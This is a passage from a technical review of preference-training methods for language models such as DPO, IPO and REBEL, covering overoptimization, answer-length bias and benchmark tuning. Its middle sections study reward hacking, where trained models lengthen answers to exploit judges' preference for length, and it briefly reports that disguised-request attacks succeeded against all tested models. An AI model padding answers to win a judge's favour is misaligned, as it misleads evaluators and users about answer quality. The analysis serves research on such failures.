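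REBEL's theoretical guarantee also applies only to the reward that REBEL optimizes, whether or not that reward matches what people want. Gao and colleagues proved that if each regression is accurate on answers like those it was trained on, at least one of the resulting models will achieve nearly as much reward as any policy that the data cover well.

The image experiment in the REBEL paper gives a visible example of overoptimization. It trained an image generator on prompts naming 45 common animals, with rewards from a model that predicts how people rate the beauty of pictures. That model tends to give its highest scores to artwork. Under both REBEL and PPO, the generator went from producing plain pictures of animals to producing artistic drawings.

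## Answer length as a form of reward hacking

Labellers and judges often prefer the longer of two answers, so training can raise a text model's score by making it write more, much as REBEL's image generator learned to produce artistic drawings. This is length exploitation if the extra text doesn't improve the answer. Most studies of it in direct preference training cover only DPO, and the evidence on IPO is thin.

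### Longer answers and better answers

An answer may also be longer because it explains more. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators compare answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did this for Tülu 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO made their answers longer and raised their win rates on AlpacaEval. It raised them by less on AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that uses opponent answers of similar length. Some of DPO's gain was therefore real, and the rest came from the judge's preference for length.

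As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then computes what the verdicts would have been had the two answers been equally long. This correction raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. However, the correction does not distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also remove some credit that a model deserves.

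### How a small difference in the data grows

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the lengths of answers in two common datasets. Chosen Reddit summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data.

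A rough calculation shows how 2.7 tokens can turn into many more. Suppose that training teaches the model only about length, so that each extra token adds a fixed amount γ to an answer's log-ratio. The gap of a training pair is then γ times the difference in length. In the Reddit data, lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, DPO's loss at β = 0.1 is lowest at γ ≈ 0.14, and IPO's loss at τ = 0.1 is lowest at γ ≈ 0.036. If the reference model's lengths follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the trained model's average length rises by

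γ × variance of length

Answer length increases by about 26 tokens for DPO and 7 for IPO. Halving either method's coefficient doubles its increase. IPO's increase is smaller because of the usual factor of four between the coefficients, and it would match DPO's at τ = 0.025.

IPO's finite target gives little protection against length exploitation. Two summaries in a training pair typically differ by about 20 tokens, which at τ = 0.1 produces a gap of 0.7, far below the target of 5. A 300-token summary would have a gap of 9 over an average one, nearly twice the target, but the dataset contains no such summary, so the loss does not penalize the overshoot. The labels may also correctly indicate that 38-token summaries are slightly better than 35-token ones without providing any evidence about 300-token ones.

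### Summing and averaging over tokens

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so longer answers generally have lower log-probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of about −35 and a 100-token answer has one of about −69.

This matters most for methods without a reference model. According to *SimPO*, a longer chosen answer starts at a disadvantage, and training on summed log-probabilities has to inflate the probability of long text to overcome it. Removing SimPO's averaging made the model write long, repetitive answers. With averaging, answers were up to 25% shorter in most cases and won more often.

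DPO and IPO subtract the reference model's log-probability, so the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios starts at zero regardless of length, but changes during training still add up over tokens. If training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01, a 200-token answer gains 2 and a 100-token answer gains 1. If the chosen answer is the longer one, this widens the gap even though the increase has nothing to do with which answer is better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* writes both losses with the same summed log-ratio, so the argument also applies to IPO in that form.

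Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but it loosens IPO's limit more for long answers than for short ones. A target gap of 0.05 per token corresponds to a whole-answer gap of 1 for two 20-token answers and 20 for two 400-token answers.

The released models described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) were trained with averaged DPO-type losses. However, averaging can lower some benchmark scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, tried it in a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the raw score fell from 58.3% to 55.7% and the Arena-Hard score from 52.1% to 44.6%. Arena-Hard has no length penalty, so shorter answers could explain part of that drop. The researchers suspect instead that averaging departs from the goal of maximizing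 an answer's total reward.

Other features of training can matter as much as the choice between sums and averages:

- *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a summed loss but produced shorter answers than DPO. The paper credits an added term that trains the model to imitate a reference-quality answer.
- *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the DPO framework but reduces the influence of the extra tokens in longer answers. Its answers were 10% to 40% shorter, and the models performed better.
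- *AIPO* (2024) found that stronger starting models generally had fewer length problems under repeated rounds of DPO. (The "IPO" in its name stands for iterative preference optimization, so its results are not evidence about the squared loss.)

### A length penalty for DPO

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. To counter this, they subtracted α times an answer's length from its reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives

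loss = −log σ(β × gap + α × [length of chosen − length of rejected])

When the chosen answer is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so training pushes less on the gap. With α = 0.01, the initial push is about 24% weaker than in ordinary DPO if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and about 24% stronger if it is 50 tokens shorter.

The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the supervised model. At the same β, win rates against the dataset's chosen answers rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias toward long ones should have lowered the penalized models' win rates.

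The penalty's benefit was clearer among models that wrote answers of similar length. An unpenalized model can also write short answers if a large β keeps it close to the reference. Penalized models with a smaller β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. Their KL distance from the reference was also larger. Answer length is therefore only loosely related to distance from the reference, and limiting one is a poor way to control the other.

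Park and colleagues also followed two runs on the dialogues for two passes through the data. Within the first 10% of the first pass, ordinary DPO nearly doubled its answer length and reached its highest win rate. After that, only the length and the KL distance kept growing. The penalized model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL distance and with answers just over half as long. The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO had quickly exploited the judge's bias without learning subtler features of good answers.

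Length does not always grow this much. Training Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, with DPO on UltraFeedback lengthened its MT-Bench answers by only 9%. The penalty reduced the increase to 7% and left the score almost unchanged (6.50 against 6.48).

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study of overoptimization added the same length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. The penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL distance, but the win rate still fell at large distances, and the penalty may even have made the fall worse. Nguyen and colleagues later got a similar result with a gold reward model. The steady improvement on the dialogues came from one setting, β = 0.1, so it doesn't contradict these sweeps. The penalty evidently addresses only one of several causes of overoptimization.

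### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues then asked whether DPO's implicit reward favours longer answers. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. A developer who checked only held-out pairs would therefore have missed this dependence on length.

Part of this contrast could arise without any bias towards length. On a model's own answers, the average log-ratio is the KL distance, which accumulates with each token. Suppose that training changes only the tone of a model's answers and adds an average of 0.05 per token to the log-ratio. The average log-ratio is then 5 for its 100-token answers and 10 for its 200-token answers, even if its answers are no longer than before. On the reference model's answers, the average log-ratio is negative. A correlation between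 implicit reward and length is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than a measured increase in length, but Park and colleagues found both.

Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to three model sizes and to checkpoints throughout training. For each checkpoint they fitted

log-ratio = γ × length + error

to answers the model had written to held-out prompts, and recorded how much of the variation length explained. They describe this regression, like the penalty experiment, only for DPO, although the rest of their study also covers IPO and SLiC.

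Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and it also explained more when the KL budget was small. One hypothesis is that models with little capacity or a small KL budget rely more on simple features such as length.

The effect of model size is hard to interpret because the 1B models also moved furthest from the reference, which could strengthen the correlation by itself. The effect of the KL budget is better evidence for the hypothesis, since a correlation that came only from accumulated movement away from the reference should weaken when the model moves less. This is consistent with the finding that a small β gives the longest answers, because length can account for a large share of a small change early on, while the answers keep getting longer as the model moves further.

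### Reward differences instead of labels

The 2025 study of QRPO is the main source of evidence on length under squared losses. Matrenok and colleagues plotted the implicit reward of answers against their length for each method's best Llama model on Magpie-Air. They measured length in standard deviations relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt, which keeps prompts that call for long answers from creating a correlation.

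DPO and SimPO showed a clear upward trend, while REBEL and QRPO showed a much weaker one. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its trend was about as steep.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the reward signal explains the difference. The reward model, ArmoRM, was trained to counteract length bias in its scores. REBEL and QRPO use those scores directly, whereas DPO and SimPO use only which answer scored higher.

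Reducing scores to labels can reintroduce a length bias. For example, in ten pairs that each have one long and one short answer, the long answer might score 0.3 higher in seven pairs and 0.7 lower in the other three. The scores favour neither length on average, so REBEL would learn no general preference for length from them. But the labels favour the long answer in 70% of the pairs. DPO would learn that preference, and so would IPO, despite its squared loss, because it uses the same labels.

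REBEL's finite target is an unlikely explanation, because the best Llama model on Magpie-Air used β = 0.000001, which makes the target gaps too wide for training to reach.

The experiment can't confirm the conjecture because the loss and the type of training signal changed together. Both methods with less bias used a squared loss on scores, while both with more bias used a logistic loss on labels. Adding IPO (squared loss, labels) and RPO-bwd (logistic-type loss, scores) would separate their effects. The four models may also have differed in KL distance, which affects the trend.

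A weak trend doesn't guarantee short answers. QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 65.6%, but only 49.8% after the length correction. A drop that large suggests that its answers were much longer than the opponent's.

### Answer lengths under IPO

Two studies allow direct comparisons of answer length between IPO and DPO. *SimPO* uses Mistral 7B models, and Huang, Li and colleagues use Llama 3 8B. Each study applies preference training to two models, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one released chat model (Instruct). Lengths are in characters for AlpacaEval and in tokens for Arena-Hard.

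| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | IPO | IPO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, supervised, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,477 | 1,380 | −7% |
| Mistral, supervised, Arena-Hard | 628 | 674 | +7% |
| Mistral Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,808 | 2,024 | +12% |
| Mistral Instruct, Arena-Hard | 518 | 740 | +43% |
| Llama 3, supervised, Arena-Hard | 921 | 675 | −27% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Arena-Hard | 533 | 546 | +2% |

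IPO's answers were longer in four of the six comparisons. For the supervised Mistral model, whether they were longer or shorter depended on the benchmark. *SimPO* likewise found that none of the tested methods consistently produced longer or shorter answers than the others.

The Llama results fit the idea that DPO amplifies length differences in the data more than IPO does. In the pairs for the supervised model, chosen answers averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, and DPO's answers were much longer than IPO's after training. In the pairs for the Instruct model, chosen answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones (357 tokens against 366), and the two methods produced answers of similar length.

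The AlpacaEval scores from the same study suggest the opposite. Correcting for length raised DPO's win rate by 5.2 points for the supervised model and 4.3 for the Instruct model, but raised IPO's by only 1.0 and 1.5. The correction favours models that write less than their opponent, so IPO's answers on that benchmark were probably longer than DPO's.

These are single models chosen for good benchmark scores, and neither study matched them by KL distance. It is also unclear whether the Mistral runs used summed or averaged IPO. *SimPO* gives the summed loss, but its code builds on a Hugging Face project, and Hugging Face has described its IPO option as averaging over tokens. None of these studies compares answer lengths under the two forms.

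## Chat benchmarks and the effect of tuning

Many published comparisons of IPO and DPO report final scores on public chat benchmarks. These scores indicate which trained model a judge prefers, but they are weak evidence about overoptimization. Which method scores higher also depends on the coefficients tried, implementation details and the starting model.

### What the benchmarks measure

MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations on eight subjects. A judge, originally GPT-4, grades 160 answers on a ten-point scale, and the score is their average. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, and the result is a win rate, usually corrected for length. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

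A final score is a single point on the curve of quality against KL distance. In the earlier invented example, the win rate peaks at a KL distance of 10, and models at distances of 2.5 and 22.5 would both win 51% of comparisons. The first would improve with further training, while the second has already overoptimized.

Tuning makes comparisons between methods fairer but makes overoptimization even harder to see, because researchers who report only the best run of a sweep leave out the runs that got worse. To show overoptimization, they have to report results for several checkpoints, coefficients or dataset sizes, preferably with the KL distance of each.

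### Scores from three sources

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO and IPO at a single coefficient. *SimPO* tuned each method separately, and Gorbatovski and colleagues reused its scores as baselines. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by an overlapping team, searched a wide range of coefficients. Its version published in 2026 includes MT-Bench scores from a newer judge, Kimi K2.5.

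All the models in the table were trained on answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The Mistral scores come from Saeidi and colleagues, the Llama 3 scores from *SimPO*, and the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 scores from the *Blur* study. "Supervised" marks pretrained models after supervised fine-tuning. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Starting model | Coefficients tried | Benchmark | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
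| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.1 for both | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | tuned separately | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | tuned separately | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | tuned separately | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | tuned separately | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | DPO 0.001–0.1, IPO 0.0007–0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
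| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | same | MT-Bench | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | same | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | same | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | same | MT-Bench | 5.31 | 5.22 |

DPO leads in six rows and IPO in four, but most of the differences are small. None of these sources reports repeating training with different seeds, so the published error bars cover only the evaluation. If the grades of individual MT-Bench answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 160 grades has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than any MT-Bench difference in the table.

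Only two differences are clearly larger than the evaluation error. Both are AlpacaEval scores from *SimPO*, where DPO leads by 3.8 and 4.7 points.

### One coefficient and three starting models

Saeidi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on about 63,000 pairs, with a coefficient of 0.1 for every method. They started separately from the pretrained model, a supervised version of it, and the released Instruct model. When they started from the pretrained model, DPO and IPO both scored below the supervised model on MT-Bench. KTO roughly matched the supervised model, as did CPO, which adds a supervised term to a logistic loss.

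With the Instruct model, IPO had the highest MT-Bench score of the four methods. KTO was the best according to the paper's text, but its score in the paper's table is 7.51, which is lower than IPO's.

Tests with known answers show how much the comparison between DPO and IPO depends on the starting model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU consists of exam questions. Each cell gives DPO's score in percent, then IPO's.

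| Starting model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 36.0 / 19.9 | 51.2 / 52.3 | 63.1 / 62.4 |
| Supervised | 30.6 / 31.3 | 44.8 / 41.4 | 59.9 / 59.9 |
| Instruct | 33.6 / 38.1 | 68.2 / 67.0 | 61.6 / 60.7 |

On GSM8K, IPO scored 16 points below DPO when training started from the pretrained model and more than 4 points above it when training started from the Instruct model, with the same preference data and coefficient. Someone who tested only one starting model could have reported a large advantage for either loss, depending on which model they chose.

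One average printed in the paper also puts DPO and IPO in the wrong order. For the supervised starting model, the paper lists DPO's average on seven reasoning tests as 65.6, below IPO's 67.2, but the seven DPO scores in that row average 68.3. The 65.6 is probably a copying error, because it matches DPO's average on the question-answering tests.

### How much a line of code can change

The shared coefficient of 0.1 is hard to interpret for IPO. Saeidi and colleagues write IPO's loss for whole answers, which would make its regularization about four times as strong as DPO's near the start of training.

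But they trained with TRL, Hugging Face's library, whose IPO option may have averaged log-probabilities over tokens. If so, for 200-token answers, a coefficient of 0.1 would be equivalent to 0.0005 applied to whole-answer log-probabilities, and IPO's regularization would be about 50 times weaker than DPO's.

Averaging could therefore make IPO less cautious than the other method instead of more cautious, even with the same reported coefficient. A developer who switches from a summed to an averaged implementation has to retune the coefficient. A published IPO score is also hard to reproduce unless the paper states which form it used, as the *Blur* study does.

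### More data, lower scores

Saeidi and colleagues also trained the supervised model on subsets of different sizes. On MT-Bench, DPO, IPO and the two other methods all did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. This comes closer to showing overoptimization than any single score does, because quality was lower after training on more pairs, even for IPO with its finite target.

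The batch size helps explain the early peak. With 8 pairs per batch, a full pass took nearly 8,000 steps, whereas the chat runs in the *Blur* study used batches of 128 and took about 480 steps. The best subsets correspond to roughly 125 to 1,250 steps, so the full runs may have lasted too long at their learning rate. The researchers instead suggest that most of the useful change happens during supervised fine-tuning, which leaves less for preference training to do. They did not report KL distances for these runs, so we cannot tell from this result whether DPO and IPO declined at the same distance.

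### A wider search on a similar recipe

*SimPO* and the *Blur* study trained their supervised 8-billion-parameter models in similar ways. Both fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. On AlpacaEval, DPO led IPO by 3.8 points in *SimPO* (18.2% to 14.4%), but IPO led by 1.4 points in the *Blur* study (28.2% to 26.8%). IPO's score was nearly twice as high in the *Blur* study as in *SimPO*.

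The later study used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, and its supervised model started slightly higher, at 10.3% against 8.5%. That difference seems too small to explain IPO's gain of almost 14 points, which more likely came from a better search for coefficients and learning rates. For the Llama models, the team tried six coefficients and three learning rates each for DPO and IPO. The best coefficients were 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, each the second-smallest in its range. A search that went no lower than 0.01, like Rho's in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, would have missed both.

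Luck also inflates the reported scores, because each method's score is the best of 18 runs. IPO's AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all 18 runs were equally good, with independent errors, the best would score about 1.5 points too high. This affects both methods, so it does not favour either, but it is as large as the difference between them.

The *Blur* study offers a partial check by averaging each method's three best settings. At 8 billion parameters, IPO averages 27.1% and DPO 26.2%, so IPO's lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9. At 3 billion, IPO averages 11.16% and DPO 11.17%. ORPO, a logistic method that uses odds instead of a reference model, had the best single score at 8 billion parameters (28.25%), but its three best settings averaged 25.7%, below both DPO and IPO.

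IPO's rank among the eight methods in the study depends on the model and benchmark. It came first on AlpacaEval with Mistral 7B and second with Llama 3.1 8B. It came sixth on MT-Bench with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but its score was only 0.11 points below the best.

### Mathematics without a judge

*Blur* repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. It trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six tests, with four random seeds. The base models' accuracy also varied between seeds, even though they had no further training, so the error estimates probably reflect the sampling of answers rather than differences between training runs.

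| Model | Supervised | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO / IPO | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 / 0.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 / 0.005 | 100 |

Both methods improved accuracy by about 8 points, and they differed by at most half a point. The 7-billion-parameter result is especially useful for judging the squared loss because its target gap of 10 is much easier to reach in about 400 steps than the gap of 500 that worked best in the chat runs. The squared loss therefore had a better chance to restrain the model, but IPO still did no better than a tuned logistic loss.

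### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues also applied their two ways of moving the reference model to chat training. They call replacing the reference every τ steps a hard update (this τ counts steps and is unrelated to IPO's coefficient). Blending the weights after every step is a soft update:

new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference

Their chat experiments used τ = 32, which replaces the reference about 14 times in one pass, and α = 0.8. With α = 0.8, each update removes four fifths of the difference in weights between the current model and the reference. The reference therefore follows the model so closely that it barely limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

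The results are win rates in percent, with the fixed reference first, then the soft update, then the hard update.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 / 27.3 / 27.7 | 14.4 / 29.5 / 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised, Arena-Hard | 15.9 / 21.3 / 20.2 | 17.8 / 19.4 / 21.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 / 43.5 / 42.8 | 35.6 / 43.6 / 42.6 |
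| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6 / 34.7 / 32.4 | 30.5 / 33.8 / 34.5 |

Updating the reference model raised the score in 15 of 16 comparisons, although some of the Arena-Hard gains are within the margin of error. IPO gained more than DPO on AlpacaEval, and its deficits there disappeared. One plausible reason is that the fixed reference had kept IPO too close to the starting model.

The tuning was uneven, however. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from *SimPO*, but they tried eight values of α and five of τ for the new versions on AlpacaEval itself. The new version of IPO scored 15.1% at α = 0.1, hardly more than IPO with a fixed reference, and 29.5% at α = 0.8, the setting in the table.

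The *Blur* study later reached nearly the same AlpacaEval scores, 26.8% for DPO and 28.2% for IPO, with a fixed reference and small coefficients. The models differ slightly, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that better tuning could have produced much of the gain on this benchmark without moving the reference.

On Anthropic's dialogues, by contrast, lowering the coefficient did not work as well as a moving reference at large KL distances. The two findings are compatible if the chat runs stopped before the peak and some of the dialogue runs went past it. The dialogue runs were also more than twice as long, at about 1,250 steps.

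To see where the probability had gone, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared a DPO model with two moving-reference models at about the same KL distance from the starting model, which required β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.03 for the others. The moving-reference models gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected answers in the dataset, and they also had better ratings. The researchers conclude that keeping probability on answers like those in the data matters more than suppressing the rejected ones. They made this check only for DPO, and the probabilities of dataset answers are only indirect evidence about where the rest of the probability went.

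Updating the reference model too often can do harm. On the dialogues, IPO lost 53.0% of comparisons with ordinary IPO and won 31.2% when the reference was replaced every 64 steps. When it was replaced every 128 steps, IPO won 46.8% and lost 35.2%. On the chat data, training became unstable with soft updates at α = 0.9 and with hard updates more often than every 16 steps. Some constraint from the reference is evidently still useful, even though the best chat settings impose little.

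### Large gains on one benchmark and none on another

Gorbatovski and colleagues also evaluated their models on MixEval, which combines questions from established tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Training the supervised Llama model with ordinary IPO raised its MixEval average from 64.8 to 70.9. IPO with soft updates scored slightly lower, at 70.8, even though soft updates had doubled IPO's AlpacaEval score.

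So the AlpacaEval gain does not reflect better knowledge or reasoning of the kind that MixEval tests. It may reflect clearer and more helpful answers, or features that raise the judge's scores for other reasons. Overoptimization can also raise a proxy score while another measure stays flat, but the contrast alone does not establish it, because MixEval and AlpacaEval measure different things.

The chat scores don't indicate safety either. Automated attacks that disguise harmful requests worked against all the DPO and IPO models, with or without reference updates. One of the two attack methods succeeded on every prompt.

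### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

The most important distinction in the *Blur* study was between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise because their losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise because their losses have separate terms for raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected answer's score.

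For Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval and the pointwise methods between 20.8% and 23.2%. The group averages differ by 5.1 points, almost four times the difference between DPO and IPO. The pairwise methods also ranked in the top four places on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If the eight methods were ranked at random, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places on a given benchmark once in 70 cases. The separation was much weaker at 3 billion parameters and absent on Reddit summaries.

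Both groups contain a method with a squared loss. Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise methods, adds two squared terms to a logistic loss. These set a target of 1/(2β) for the chosen answer's log-ratio and −1/(2β) for the rejected answer's. In principle, as with QRPO, separate targets penalize a model that makes both answers much less likely. Yet Cal-DPO scored 23.2%, while IPO scored 28.2%. Cal-DPO's best β was 0.0003, which puts the targets at about 1,667 and −1,667, too far away to constrain either answer's probability.

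The researchers explain the advantage of pairwise methods by what happens when both scores shift together. This leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. ASFT, for example, has the loss

−log σ(score of chosen) − log σ(−score of rejected)

When both scores shift by the same amount, the slope of the pointwise loss is σ(score of chosen) + σ(score of rejected) − 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, the slope is 0.61, so lowering both scores reduces the loss even though the ranking is already right. The paper suggests that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to remove differences in average score between prompts, which leaves less for pairs that are hard to rank.

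They tested this on small neural networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging over 1,000 seeds. When some prompts had a higher average score than others, pairwise losses ranked answers more accurately at intermediate sizes, such as three units. The advantage disappeared in networks with more than four units, and no method had an advantage when the prompts had equal averages. IPO behaved like the other pairwise losses. The test supports the explanation, but these networks are far smaller than a language model.

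Because joint shifts do not change a pairwise loss, the loss can also leave the KL distance unbounded. The *Blur* results suggest that removing this invariance can lower answer quality, at least when training is short and offline.

### Tuning and starting models compared with the choice of loss

Changes to the training procedure produced larger differences than the choice between DPO and IPO. ORPO originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. When the *Blur* study separated the stages, ORPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 14.8% to 24.1%. Adding a tuned coefficient to ASFT raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%.

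The amount of supervised fine-tuning also matters, but with diminishing returns. In the same study, most methods fine-tuned on 5% to 10% of UltraChat reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval score they got with the full dataset. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than most of the others, so a comparison with very little supervised data would favour them.

The starting model has the largest effect. Across the studies covered here, 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts had length-corrected AlpacaEval scores of 18.2%, 26.8%, 39.4%, 40.3% and 44.9%. The two highest-scoring models started from Instruct models that already scored more than 20%, and were trained on answers those Instruct models had written. These DPO scores span almost 27 points, more than five times the largest AlpacaEval difference between DPO and IPO in any comparison above. Comparing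 an IPO score from one paper with a DPO score from another therefore cannot show which loss is better.
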